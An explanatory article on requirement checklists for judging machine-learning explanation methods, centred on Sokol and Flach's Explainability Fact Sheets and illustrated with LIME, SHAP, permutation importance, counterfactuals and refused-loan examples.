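# Requirement checklists for judging explanation methods: Explainability Fact Sheets and their successors

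## Explanation methods and why lists of requirements were written for them

An explanation method takes a machine-learning model, and usually one of its inputs, and returns information meant to show why the model behaves as it does. Researchers have published dozens of such methods, and two of them applied to the same output often give different reasons for it. A requirement checklist names the properties an explanation method should have, such as returning the same explanation on every run, and the person filling it in reports on each one. The best-known checklist is *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020), a template of 36 requirements under five headings (functional, operational, usability, safety and validation).

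### One refused loan

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) describes how a simulated lender decides several loan applications. It uses real data on 71,938 loans from the lending platform Lending Club, all at 13% annual interest over three years. The researchers trained a model on 70% of these loans to estimate an applicant's probability of default from twelve features, including the loan amount, annual income and length of credit history. The simulated lender refuses anyone whose estimated probability exceeds 23%. It refused one applicant, labelled Loan 1, who had asked for $28,000.

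SHAP, a method described below, gives each feature a number for its contribution to the refusal. The largest number fell on the loan amount.

The researchers then looked for counterfactual explanations, which are sets of features, all of them needed, whose change would have reversed the decision. They replaced the applicant's values with average ones and found six such explanations. One changes only the loan amount, which was $16,122 above average. The other five each change the applicant's income, which was $9,065 below average, and one or two other features.

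For a third explanation, they replaced the overall average with the value expected of an approved applicant who was similar in other respects. This left only one counterfactual, that the applicant's income was $32,568 lower than expected. The loan amount, which SHAP had ranked first, dropped out because it was now only $123 above the expected figure.

These explanations differ because they answer different questions and compare the applicant with different people. All of them were calculated correctly, and the model was a simple logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so anyone could have read its weights. Some of the six counterfactuals are also odd as advice. With interest rate and term fixed, the loan amount determines the monthly instalment, yet one counterfactual lowers the amount without changing the instalment, and another changes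 the instalment but not the amount. Two more raise one end of the applicant's credit-score band but not the other.

Of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% had run into such conflicts in their day-to-day work.

### Models and kinds of explanation

A trained model is a function, which Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) write as $f: \mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}$ in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. The function takes a list of $d$ numbers describing a person and returns one number, such as a risk score. A learning algorithm constructs $f$ from training data, which consists of pairs of past inputs and their known outcomes. Making a decision is a separate step, which usually involves comparing the score with a threshold.

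A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why an applicant got a particular score. A global explanation covers the whole model, such as which features it relies on across all applicants. Sokol and Flach add an intermediate scope, the cohort, which is a subgroup of the data or a region of the model's input space.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. An ante-hoc explanation comes from the predicting model itself, as when a bank reads the weights of a linear model. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a finished model. It often relies on a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one across all inputs or only near one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a bank whose credit model combines several hundred decision trees. Such a model has no weight per feature for the bank to report, whereas the bank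 could read an explanation directly from a short decision tree or a sparse logistic regression.

Lenders accept this difficulty for the sake of accuracy. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) reports that the standard practice in credit scoring is to train whatever model predicts best and explain it afterwards with SHAP or LIME. The reasons given to an applicant therefore depend on how those methods work.

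### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME can explain any model, because it needs only the model's outputs. LIME relies on the idea that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still be nearly linear near one input.

The procedure begins by redescribing the input $x$ in terms a person can read. For a text this is a string of ones and zeros, one per word, recording whether the word is present. For an image, each digit stands for a patch of similar pixels. LIME then generates thousands of altered copies by keeping a random selection of the words or patches and removing the rest. It runs the model on every copy $z$ and records the output $f(z)$. Each copy receives a weight that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the original:

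$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

Finally LIME fits a linear surrogate $g$ to the recorded outputs, choosing its coefficients to make the weighted squared error as small as possible:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $z'$ is the string of ones and zeros for the copy $z$. The surrogate may use at most $K$ words or patches. A preliminary regression, the Lasso, selects them, and a least-squares fit that uses the distance weights then sets their coefficients, which are the explanation.

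Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one message, the most influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group, so the classifier had learnt a quirk of message headers that could not be detected from its accuracy alone.

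The altered copies lie both near the original and far from it, and only the weights make the result local. The width $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood, and the user must choose $\sigma$, $K$ and the number of copies. Tables of numbers require further choices, since a loan amount cannot simply be left out. In *What and How of Machine Learning Transparency*, Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues (2022) divide surrogate explainers of this type into three replaceable parts: the readable representation, the sampling, and the generation of the explanation. For tables, they create the readable representation by cutting columns into quartiles or using a decision tree, and they sample new points from a Gaussian distribution, among other options. They warn that an off-the-shelf combination may perform poorly on a particular problem.

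### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value. In cooperative game theory, the Shapley value divides the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. SHAP treats the features as participants and divides among them the difference between the model's prediction for one input and a baseline, its average prediction. The result is an attribution, an explanation that gives each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction.

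Let $F$ be the set of all features and let $v(S)$ be the output to be expected from the model when only the features in the subset $S$ are known. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The difference in the last bracket is what learning feature $i$ adds once the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The score is therefore the average effect of learning feature $i$ over all orderings.

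Take an invented model with two features. The average predicted risk of default is 10%. It rises to 18% when only this applicant's loan amount is known, to 14% when only the income is known, and to 30% when both are. There are two orders, each with weight one half:

- Loan amount: ½ × (18 − 10) + ½ × (30 − 14) = 12 percentage points
- Income: ½ × (14 − 10) + ½ × (30 − 18) = 8 percentage points

The scores add up to 20, the difference between 30% and the baseline of 10%. The amount alone adds 8 points, and the income alone adds 4. The other 8 points appear only when the two occur together, and the formula splits them equally.

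Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one score per feature, only SHAP values have three properties: local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the baseline and the scores sum to the prediction. Missingness means that an absent feature scores zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, its score does not fall.

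The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly, because the number of subsets doubles with each feature; the loan model's twelve features already give 4,096. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose approximation, fits a weighted linear regression to altered copies of the input, much as LIME does, but its weights depend on how many features are present. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so software fills the gaps with values from a data set. The usual shortcut treats the features as independent. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that when features are dependent, this shortcut and a true conditional expectation yield different Shapley values.

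For a linear model with independent features, the formula simplifies to $\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - E(x_i))$, the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. Lundberg and Lee give the model's intercept as the baseline, but the baseline and the $\phi_i$ add up to the model's prediction only if the baseline is the average prediction. The average prediction equals the intercept when, for instance, all features have mean zero.

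An average over orderings can hide how a decision came about. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* shows this with another refused applicant, Loan 4, for whom only the loan amount and income may vary. At the original threshold, setting either one to its average value would have reversed the refusal. With a threshold 2.5 percentage points lower, both would have had to change. SHAP, computed on the decision, gives each feature 0.5 in both cases, although the applicant's options differ. Shapley values computed on the prediction can also mislead. In one of the paper's constructed examples, the feature with the highest value (10, against 6 for each of the other two) cannot affect the decision, because the prediction clears the threshold without it.

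### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is a global method and needs no surrogate. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, trace it to Leo Breiman's work on random forests in 2001. The documentation of a widely used Python library, scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, sets out the steps. One measures the model's score $s$ on a data set with known outcomes, for example its accuracy. One then shuffles a single column at random, so that each row receives some other row's value for that feature, and measures the score again. After $K$ shuffles of column $j$, with scores $s_{k,j}$, the importance is the average loss:

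$$i_j = s - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{k,j}$$

Shuffling a feature's column leaves the model unchanged and keeps the column's overall distribution, but breaks its connection with the outcome. In scikit-learn's example, a linear model of diabetes data explains 0.356 of the variance in held-out cases. Averaged over 30 shuffles, shuffling a blood measurement called s5 lowers this figure by 0.204, body-mass index by 0.176 and blood pressure by 0.088. Fisher and colleagues prefer a ratio, the model's error with the column shuffled divided by its error with the column intact. A ratio of 2 means that the error doubles, and 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature.

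The figures depend on how performance is measured: sex passes scikit-learn's cut-off for a clear effect with explained variance but not with percentage error. Correlated columns are a more serious problem. When two columns carry much the same information, the model can still use one while the other is scrambled, so both may look unimportant. In scikit-learn's breast-cancer example, every feature would look unimportant on a naive reading of the results. The loan data contain at least two such pairs: the loan amount and the instalment, and the two ends of the credit-score band.

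Permutation importance also cannot explain the decision on Loan 1 to the applicant, because it measures what the model's accuracy depends on across a whole data set. LIME and SHAP describe a single output, and they can be computed without knowing whether that output was right.

### The missing answer key

A lender can check a model's prediction after three years by comparing it with whether the borrower repaid. There is no such record of the true reason for a refusal, so an explanation of the refusal cannot be checked the same way.

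Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no such reason that could be recorded. Even an expert with full access to the function could not find a unique one, because "how much did this feature contribute?" has no single mathematical meaning. In their account, LIME measures how steeply the function changes near the input, SHAP compares the input with a reference population, and counterfactual methods measure the distance to the point where the decision flips. They ran four methods on one person's prediction from a tree-based model of income data. SHAP gave a large score to the first of the twelve features, while scores derived from DiCE, a counterfactual method, ranked the ninth highest. They write that asking which explanation is more correct is like asking which of two ways of clustering unlabelled data is more correct.

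The uniqueness proof for Shapley values determines the scores only after someone has accepted the three properties and decided what it means for a feature to be missing. Loan 1 shows how much the second decision matters. A logistic regression is linear on the log-odds scale, so the short formula applies there, with the chosen reference value in place of the average. The loan amount's weight is multiplied by $16,122 when the reference is the average applicant, but by $123 when it is similar approved applicants. Sarpong and Commey call the question of which attribution is correct "usually ill-posed", since it amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers.

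Counterfactuals are somewhat easier to verify, because anyone who can run the model can check whether a smaller loan would have been approved. But they lack a rule for choosing among the true answers, and there can be many. On a standard German credit data set, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each individual.

Attributions can still be partly checked. Researchers can rule out a method whose output does not depend on the model, and they can build an artificial data set with known characteristics and check whether the explanations match them. But for an ordinary model trained on ordinary data, people have to judge an explanation method by whether it has the properties they want.

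### Property lists and documentation templates before 2020

Inventors of explanation methods often listed the properties they thought explanations should have. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, wanted explanations that a person can understand, that match the model near the input, that work for any model and that help people understand the model as a whole. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, set three mathematical conditions. The two lists overlap less than their similar terms suggest. "Local fidelity" in the LIME paper means agreement with the model near the input, while "local accuracy" in the SHAP paper requires an exact match at the input itself. According to Lundberg and Lee, LIME with its usual settings can violate local accuracy.

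Other researchers chose properties to suit a particular study. Sokol and Flach cite work by Kulesza and colleagues, who assessed visual explanations of music recommendations for soundness and completeness. Kulesza and colleagues assessed explanations of an email classifier for a different set of properties, including brevity and whether people could act on the explanation. Lakkaraju and colleagues defined some of these properties mathematically. Sokol and Flach found that nobody had gathered the various properties into one organised list.

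The fact sheet format had precedents. In 2018 Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, one of several templates for recording how a data set was created, what its features measure and what it is for. Model cards applied the idea to trained models. IBM's FactSheets, which Arnold and colleagues described in 2019, applied it to AI services, whose suppliers would declare capabilities, constraints and biases. Sokol and Flach brought the same kind of self-reporting to explanation methods. They considered this more practical because anyone familiar with a published explanation method can fill in a sheet for it, whereas a datasheet requires knowing how the data were collected, and companies usually treat their AI services as trade secrets.

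Sokol and Flach base part of their case for the list on LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues had called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant copies receive little weight, and they did not include stability among their desired characteristics. Later studies found that LIME's explanations were unstable and that its notion of locality had shortcomings. Sokol and Flach believe that a list of requirements could have averted some of these problems. Nobody can test that, but the stability check they propose was already practical in 2016. It consists of running the method repeatedly on one input and measuring how much the explanation varies. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree forest took less than three seconds on a laptop.

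## How an Explainability Fact Sheet is organised

Sokol and Flach compiled their 36 requirements by surveying papers that introduced new explanation methods, to see which criteria had guided the design and evaluation, and papers from computer science and the social sciences that proposed criteria directly. They merged ideas published under different names but otherwise tried to leave nothing out. They do not regard the list as final.

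The headings follow the roles of the people who would use a sheet, so some ideas appear twice. For example, two items cover how widely an explanation applies. An engineer needs to know whether a method explains one prediction or a whole model (F4), and a refused applicant needs to know whether the reason for the refusal would also apply to someone else (U3).

Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, objects that more than 30 dimensions are too many to give the overview a taxonomy should, but concedes that Sokol and Flach meant to list attributes, not build a taxonomy. The long list avoids a problem Speith found in shorter schemes, which variously place LIME under surrogate models, simplification or feature importance. A fact sheet can include all three descriptions because it has separate entries for how LIME relates to the model, what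 kind of explanation it gives and what terms the explanation uses.

### The five headings

The functional requirements, F1 to F9, establish whether a method can be applied to a given task. Sokol and Flach intend them for an engineer who must find and deploy a method for a particular use. The operational requirements, O1 to O10, cover how people will interact with the explanations once the method is deployed and what they need to know beforehand. The usability requirements, U1 to U11, are written from the point of view of the recipient, who wants an explanation that is true, clear and useful. The safety requirements, S1 to S4, cover how the explanations affect privacy and security and how robust they are. The validation requirements, V1 and V2, cover how the method has been tested.

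In practice, one person will consult several headings. Sokol's slides on the fact sheet, *Taxonomy of Explainable ML*, give sample questions for three roles. A researcher whose method works only with models that output numbers asks whether it suits probabilistic classifiers as well as regression (F2). An engineer at a music service asks whether the method is fast enough to explain recommendations in real time (F5) and whether listeners with no training in machine learning will understand the explanations (O6 and U9). An auditor asks whether the explanation will be the same tomorrow (S3) and whether it leaks sensitive information (S1).

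| Code | Requirement | What the author of a sheet reports |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Problem supervision level | Supervised, semi-supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement learning |
| F2 | Problem type | Classification, regression or clustering |
| F3 | Explanation target | Data, models or predictions |
| F4 | Explanation breadth/scope | One case, a cohort or the whole model |
| F5 | Computational complexity | Time, memory and computing power needed |
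| F6 | Applicable model class | Any model, one family of models or one model type |
| F7 | Relation to the predictive system | Ante-hoc or post-hoc |
| F8 | Compatible feature types | Numerical, ordinal or categorical |
| F9 | Caveats and assumptions | Any other limits on use |
| O1 | Explanation family | Associations, contrasts or causal mechanisms |
| O2 | Explanatory medium | Numbers, pictures, text or formal argument |
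| O3 | System interaction | Static or interactive |
| O4 | Explanation domain | The model's own terms or a translation of them |
| O5 | Data and model transparency | Whether people must understand the features or the model |
| O6 | Explanation audience | Background knowledge needed |
| O7 | Function of the explanation | Transparency, accountability or fairness |
| O8 | Causality vs. actionability | Whether causal conclusions are safe |
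| O9 | Trust vs. performance | Accuracy lost in making the system explainable |
| O10 | Provenance | Whether the explanation comes from the model, the data or both |
| U1 | Soundness | How truthfully the explanation reflects the model |
| U2 | Completeness | How far it holds beyond the case at hand |
| U3 | Contextfullness | The conditions under which it holds |
| U4 | Interactiveness | Whether recipients can steer it |
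| U5 | Actionability | Whether recipients can act on it |
| U6 | Chronology | Whether recent events take priority |
| U7 | Coherence | Fit with what recipients already believe |
| U8 | Novelty | Whether it goes beyond the obvious |
| U9 | Complexity | Fit with recipients' skills |
| U10 | Personalisation | Adjustment to the individual |
| U11 | Parsimony | Brevity |
| S1 | Information leakage | What it reveals about the model and its training data |
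| S2 | Explanation misuse | How easily someone could copy or game the model |
| S3 | Explanation invariance | Whether the same or similar inputs get matching explanations |
| S4 | Explanation quality | Confidence of the prediction and closeness to the training data |
| V1 | User studies | Tests with people |
| V2 | Synthetic experiments | Tests on simulated data or tasks |

### Functional requirements

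A lender whose credit model combines several hundred decision trees could use the functional entries to rule out explanation methods. The method must handle the lender's type of prediction (F2), work with tree ensembles (F6) and accept the features in the data (F8). F8 takes some care to check because some model software accepts a category, such as the purpose of a loan, only after someone converts it into columns of zeros and ones. This conversion makes the model incompatible with some explanation methods.

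For F5, Sokol and Flach accept either a formula for how the amount of computation grows with the size of the problem or a measured time. For example, they would accept the average time taken to explain one data point over 1,000 runs, with fixed settings, on a single-core processor with 16 GB of memory. A method that explains both single predictions and whole models needs an answer for each.

F7 separates ante-hoc from post-hoc methods and adds a special case of post-hoc method, the mimic, which is a surrogate for the whole model. The answer to F6 can determine the answer to F7, because a method that works with any model cannot use the internal workings of a particular one and so must be post-hoc. The extra layer of modelling may make such a method less sound.

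F9 covers whatever the other entries leave out. Typical caveats are that a method assumes independent features, or that its designers have tested it only on texts of up to 100 tokens. Even an ante-hoc explanation needs this entry. For example, a bank that explains a linear model by its weights must put the features on a common scale before comparing the weights, because the size of a weight depends on the unit of measurement. The weight per dollar of income is a thousand times smaller than the weight per thousand dollars.

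### Operational requirements

O1 uses a three-part classification that Hilary Johnson and Peter Johnson published in 1993 for rule-based expert systems. The first kind of explanation links features or past examples to a prediction, as SHAP scores do. The second draws a contrast, as counterfactuals do. The third sets out a causal mechanism, which requires a causal model.

The medium (O2) limits what an explanation can convey, since a plot can show only three dimensions, or four if it is animated. O4 and O5 deal with features that mean nothing to people. Sokol and Flach compare a prediction explained by a room's temperature with one explained by the squared sum of its temperature and height. Even an accurate score for the squared sum would not help most people understand the prediction, so the designer has to translate the features into something readable or explain by example.

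Under O7, the fact sheet states the method's intended use, because a method that works for debugging may mislead people when used for another purpose. O8 is meant to prevent one such error. For example, a counterfactual may correctly show an applicant that the model would approve her loan if she repaid an existing one. But repaying it may not make her less likely to default, because the counterfactual describes the model, which may have learnt only a correlation.

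O9 matters most when a lender considers replacing an accurate model with a simpler one. For O10, Sokol and Flach give two extreme cases. A k-nearest-neighbours classifier predicts from the most similar training examples, so showing those examples explains the prediction from data alone. A k-means model sorts data into clusters, and listing the cluster centres gives an explanation from the model alone.

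### Rules for filling in a sheet

Some requirements call for a measurement or a definite answer, and others for an argument. An author can time a method for F5 and state which models it supports for F6. Coherence with a recipient's beliefs has no single correct value, so for U7 the author must explain what coherence means for the method, then either argue that the method meets the requirement or run a user study. Sokol and Flach think that discussing a vague property still helps a reader judge whether a method is suitable.

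Whoever fills in a sheet should also make clear whether each entry concerns the theory, the algorithm or the code, since a method can lose its theoretical properties when it is implemented. Sokol and Flach found an example in the standard LIME software for tables. The software cuts each column into bins and samples from those bins, then draws a random value within each sampled bin because the model needs actual numbers. A sheet about the general idea of LIME would not mention this procedure or its two effects: the altered copies spread over much more of the data than the word "local" suggests, and the explanations acquire an additional source of randomness.

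Sheets carry version numbers so that readers notice when an entry changes. Sokol and Flach proposed keeping the template and all completed sheets in one online repository, where anyone could contribute and others could review the contributions. They consider a method's designers and programmers the best people to write its sheet, though it can be written in stages and after publication.

Designers can also use the template as a work sheet while developing a method. Sokol and Flach support this use by pointing to other fields, where checklists prevent some of the obvious mistakes that experienced people make under stress or through routine. Surgical teams, for example, count their instruments after an operation.

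Sokol and Flach called their list a "fact sheet" rather than a "standard", "guidelines" or "recommendations" because they wanted people to feel free to fill in as much or as little as they liked. They had no power to enforce a standard, and they feared that calling the list a standard would discourage people from using it and slow research. They left standard-setting to organisations such as the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, and suggested that their list might serve as a basis. Because people choose which entries to fill in, two sheets may have few completed entries in common.

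### A refused loan and the recipient's requirements

Sokol's slides illustrate the requirements with one counterfactual: "Had you been 10 years younger, your loan application would be accepted." Suppose that the applicant also has three unpaid loans, as in another of Sokol and Flach's examples, and that repaying any one of them would also have reversed the refusal.

With context (U3), the applicant knows where the explanation stops applying. Sokol's example is a remark that the explanation holds only for people older than 25. When there are several reasons, context also includes the weight of each, because people cannot infer it from the order of a list. An author can measure one aspect of context by counting how many cases in a data set a single explanation covers.

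This counterfactual fails the actionability requirement (U5), since nobody can become ten years younger. Sokol and Flach use age as their example of a reason that leaves an applicant without options, and the number of active loans as a better one. Yet the slides have a tick beside U5. The tick makes sense for counterfactuals as a type, because a designer can restrict them to things an applicant can change, but it is wrong for this one. In any fact sheet, a method may be credited with a property that a particular explanation lacks.

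An interactive system (U4) would let the applicant reject the age explanation and ask for another. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes one called Glass-Box, which answers spoken or typed questions about a decision tree trained on German credit data. If the applicant asks "Why?", the system gives the shortest counterfactual. "Why despite?" excludes a feature that the applicant names, such as age, and "Why given?" requires the answer to include one. The system compares the branch of the tree that led to the refusal with the branches that lead to approval, and looks for the one that requires the fewest changes. Applicants can also ask "What if?" and supply their own altered details.

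Under the chronology requirement (U6), the explanation should name the newest of the three loans. Any of the three would be logically valid, but people find recent causes more natural. Glass-Box does not account for chronology because its data contain no dates.

The remaining requirements depend on who the applicant is:

- Coherence (U7): the explanation should fit what she already believes about lending. At a minimum, it should respect general truths such as the order of numbers.
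- Novelty (U8): it should not tell her what she knows already. If she is well aware that debts count against her, a more surprising reason will teach her more.
- Complexity (U9): it should mention loans and income, and leave out the structure of the tree unless she asks for it.
- Personalisation (U10): the system should take account of her knowledge and expectations, either by asking her or by having the information built in.
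- Parsimony (U11): it should give the fewest reasons that fill the gaps in her understanding.

Sokol and Flach consider personalisation the hardest requirement to meet, and coherence, novelty and complexity all depend on it. For example, a system can't make its explanation coherent with a user's beliefs if it has no information about them. Glass-Box approximates those beliefs by recording which features the user has mentioned and which answers it has already given. A feature that has not come up yet counts as novel.

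Sokol and Flach showed Glass-Box to six people with a general background in AI and to eleven visitors at a research festival. Many were satisfied with the answers and said the personalised explanations gave them information the default one had not. Some worried that they could not argue with the system or convince it that a decision was wrong. All of them had approached the device out of interest and gave their opinions informally, so the trial showed which parts of the system they liked and disliked, but not whether they understood the decisions better.

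A larger experiment gives reason for caution about U4. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) had 306 people act as lenders and judge loan applications from eleven features, first alone and then with a model's prediction and, in some groups, explanations. These included SHAP scores, counterfactuals and the path through a decision tree, which participants explored either on a dashboard or in conversation. Conversation improved understanding and trust slightly compared with the dashboard. But participants with either interface relied too much on the model's advice, and more so when a large language model ran the conversation. He et al. suspect that exploring explanations led people to overestimate how well they understood the system. Interactive explanations may therefore make a loan officer less critical, even if they help an applicant find the reason she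 needs.

### Requirements that conflict

Coherence and novelty conflict. If the applicant believes that lenders care only about income, an explanation based on income will seem right to her but teach her little. One based on the age of her newest loan might teach her something, but people tend to disregard information that contradicts their beliefs. Sokol and Flach advise surprising people while staying consistent with what they already believe, as long as those beliefs are correct. This does not resolve the hardest case, in which the applicant's beliefs are false and she most needs an explanation that contradicts them. Sokol and Flach did not explore the trade-off when they demonstrated Glass-Box.

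Research on human explanation supports several of the requirements but does not show how to balance them. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller's review of work in the social sciences, reports Paul Thagard's theory that people more readily accept explanations that agree with their prior beliefs. According to the theory, people also prefer explanations that cite fewer causes and those that account for more events, all else being equal. All else is rarely equal in a loan refusal, where the shortest reason may be the one the applicant finds hardest to believe.

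Brevity also conflicts with coherence in practice. "Coherence" has a different sense here, which is how well the parts of an explanation connect, and the fact sheet has no separate entry for it. Glass-Box sometimes gave what its designers call a long "monologue", mostly because it repeated the applicant's conditions to make sure it was answering the question the applicant meant. *Explainable agency* (2024) describes a user study in which one way of shortening an explanation was to remove the rules that connected premises to conclusions. When the researchers kept the rules as footnotes, most participants commented that they were helpful. A designer who scored well on U11 by cutting such rules could make the explanation harder to follow.

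Actionability can conflict with using explanations to check fairness. The applicant can't act on the age counterfactual, but it may be just what she needs if she suspects discrimination. When someone asks Glass-Box whether a decision is fair, the system looks for a counterfactual that changes a protected attribute and reports unfair treatment if it finds one. A lender that removed age from its explanations to make them more actionable would also hide the model's use of age.

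Interactiveness is a risk for the lender because each answer from Glass-Box reveals an exact threshold in the tree, and someone who asked enough questions could reconstruct the tree. Sokol and Flach do not rank the requirements, because their importance varies with the application and the audience. They ask designers to choose among them and justify the choice.

### How much explanation people can use

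The demand for brevity is based on the assumption that long explanations overwhelm people. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues tested this with a music recommender in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013). The recommender first searched about 200,000 listeners on the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose taste was most like a participant's, and took their favourite artists. It then used a classifier made of 100 decision trees to choose songs by those artists.

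Seventeen people aged 19 to 34, none with a background in computer science, each listened to up to eight recommended songs and received explanations on paper. The researchers varied soundness by explaining the real classifier, a single tree trained to imitate it, or a tree with only one feature. They varied completeness, meaning how much of the system an explanation described, by showing 5, 10 or 15 of the similar listeners and by including or omitting the system's confidence and a flow chart of the whole process. One group received explanations high in both qualities, one received explanations medium in both, and the other two groups each received explanations high in one quality and low in the other.

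After every song, a researcher asked the participant why the system had recommended it. Kulesza and colleagues counted the correct statements in these answers and in a final questionnaire, subtracted the incorrect ones, and converted the result to a score from 0 to 10. They used this score as a measure of the quality of the participant's mental model, or internal picture of how the system works.

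Three of the four highest scores came from the group with the fullest and most truthful explanations, while most of the medium group scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overload people and the medium ones to work best. Participants in the two groups with high completeness made an average of 5.5 correct and 4.6 incorrect mentions of song features, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 in the other groups.

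Truthful detail alone was less helpful. People who received an accurate account of the classifier but little about the rest of the system had some of the worst mental models. Participants in the two high-soundness groups expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail 7.0 times on average, compared with 3.3 times in the other groups. They concentrated on the complicated sheet about the song and looked less often at the flow chart.

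Participants who saw the one-feature explanations alongside a full description of the system thought the benefits well worth the effort, but the three lowest trust scores also came from this group. One member could not understand why loudness kept appearing in the explanation. Kulesza and colleagues recommend explanations that are both sound and complete. If users find these too much work, designers should reduce soundness before completeness.

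Each group had four or five people, so these patterns need checking in a larger study. The participants also had up to two hours and a researcher prompting them after each song, and few loan applicants will have that much time or help. Even so, the result is evidence against reading U11 to mean that a shorter explanation is always better.

The experiment by Kulesza and colleagues is weaker evidence for U2, although Sokol and Flach cite it there. They repeat the advice to put completeness before soundness, but completeness on the fact sheet means how far an explanation holds beyond its own case. Kulesza and colleagues varied how much of the system they described and never tested whether an explanation of one song carried over to another. A lender who followed the advice under U2 would be relying on an experiment that tested a different kind of completeness.

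### The completed sheet for LIME

Sokol and Flach published the template with one completed sheet, for LIME. Its functional entries are mostly short and definite. LIME explains predictions (F3), its explanations are local (F4) and it is post-hoc (F7). The entry for F6 is "model agnostic", with the qualification that the official software fits a linear regression and so requires classifiers to output probabilities, not just labels. The entry for F5 lists the computationally intensive steps, such as running the model on every altered copy, but gives no formula or timing, so an engineer could not tell from it whether LIME is fast enough.

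Among the operational entries, O3 is "static" and O8 is that the explanations are not causal and do not directly guide action. The reason, given in U5, is that LIME indicates how important a factor was but not how much an applicant would have to change it.

The entries for chronology, coherence and novelty are one sentence each, to the effect that LIME does not account for them. S4 is equally brief. Such entries are still useful to a lender, who learns that something other than LIME must provide these properties. A programmer could add dates to the loan data and list the newest loan first among the reasons without altering LIME. Coherence (U7) and novelty (U8) are harder to add because they require information about the applicant. Few general-purpose methods have that information, so an accurate entry would be the same for many of them, and U7 and U8 would do little to distinguish the methods.

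Other entries depend on how the author reads the requirement. U3 is marked "not applicable" on the grounds that a LIME explanation does not generalise beyond its data point. But the template's definition of context includes making clear that an explanation is strictly local, which a one-line caption could do. According to U10, LIME explanations cannot be personalised. Yet in the Glass-Box paper, Sokol and Flach propose personalising this type of explanation for images by letting people merge or split the patches of pixels before the method scores them. The LIME sheet lists the same kind of adjustment under U4 as available to technical users. Since two entries by the same authors can differ in this way, entries by rival designers will need careful reading.

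In *How to choose an Explainability Method?*, Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021) argue that part of the difficulty comes from Sokol and Flach's template, which mixes properties of a method with needs of the people it serves, especially under the operational and usability headings. They add that a general answer about a need may be too vague to use. Complexity, for example, can refer to the length of an explanation, its format or the kind of features in it. An author could answer for one specific use, but would then need a new sheet for each further use. Vermeire and colleagues therefore propose separate documents for the method and the needs, and would have an expert match the two in each case.

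## Soundness and completeness

Sokol and Flach treat two of the usability requirements, soundness (U1) and completeness (U2), as measures of an explanation's fidelity to the model. Soundness is how truthfully the explanation reflects the model; other authors call it fidelity, faithfulness or correctness. Completeness is how far the explanation holds beyond the case it was produced for. Sokol and Flach warn that a method may improve one at the expense of the other.

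According to *Explainability Fact Sheets*, soundness does not apply to ante-hoc explanations, because the same algorithm makes the prediction and explains it. A post-hoc method can introduce errors of its own, so its fact sheet should report how large they are. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure these errors. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evaluation metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. Eighteen of these groups directly target fidelity, more than target any other property. Few metrics of any kind come with a threshold for a good explanation.

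### Comparing a surrogate with the model

When the explanation is a surrogate, anyone can run it and the original model on the same cases and compare the outputs. Sokol and Flach suggest average rank correlation, which measures how similarly the two order the cases. Their LIME sheet uses mean squared error instead. LIME already minimises a distance-weighted version of this error when it fits the surrogate.

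These measures can disagree about the same surrogate. Take an invented lending model with two features, A and B, each either low (0) or high (1). The model outputs 1, for approval, only if both are high, and otherwise 0. There are 1,000 applicants, 250 for each of the four combinations. The linear surrogate that fits all of them best is

$$g = -0.25 + 0.5A + 0.5B$$

The surrogate outputs −0.25 when both features are low, 0.25 when one is high and 0.75 when both are. Every output is off by 0.25, so the mean squared error is 0.0625. The rank correlation is 0.82 rather than 1 because the surrogate ranks applicants with one high feature above those with none, while the model treats them alike. But if an output above 0.5 counts as approval, the surrogate makes the same decision as the model for all 1,000 applicants. A fact sheet could therefore show a noticeable error or perfect agreement, depending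 on the measure.

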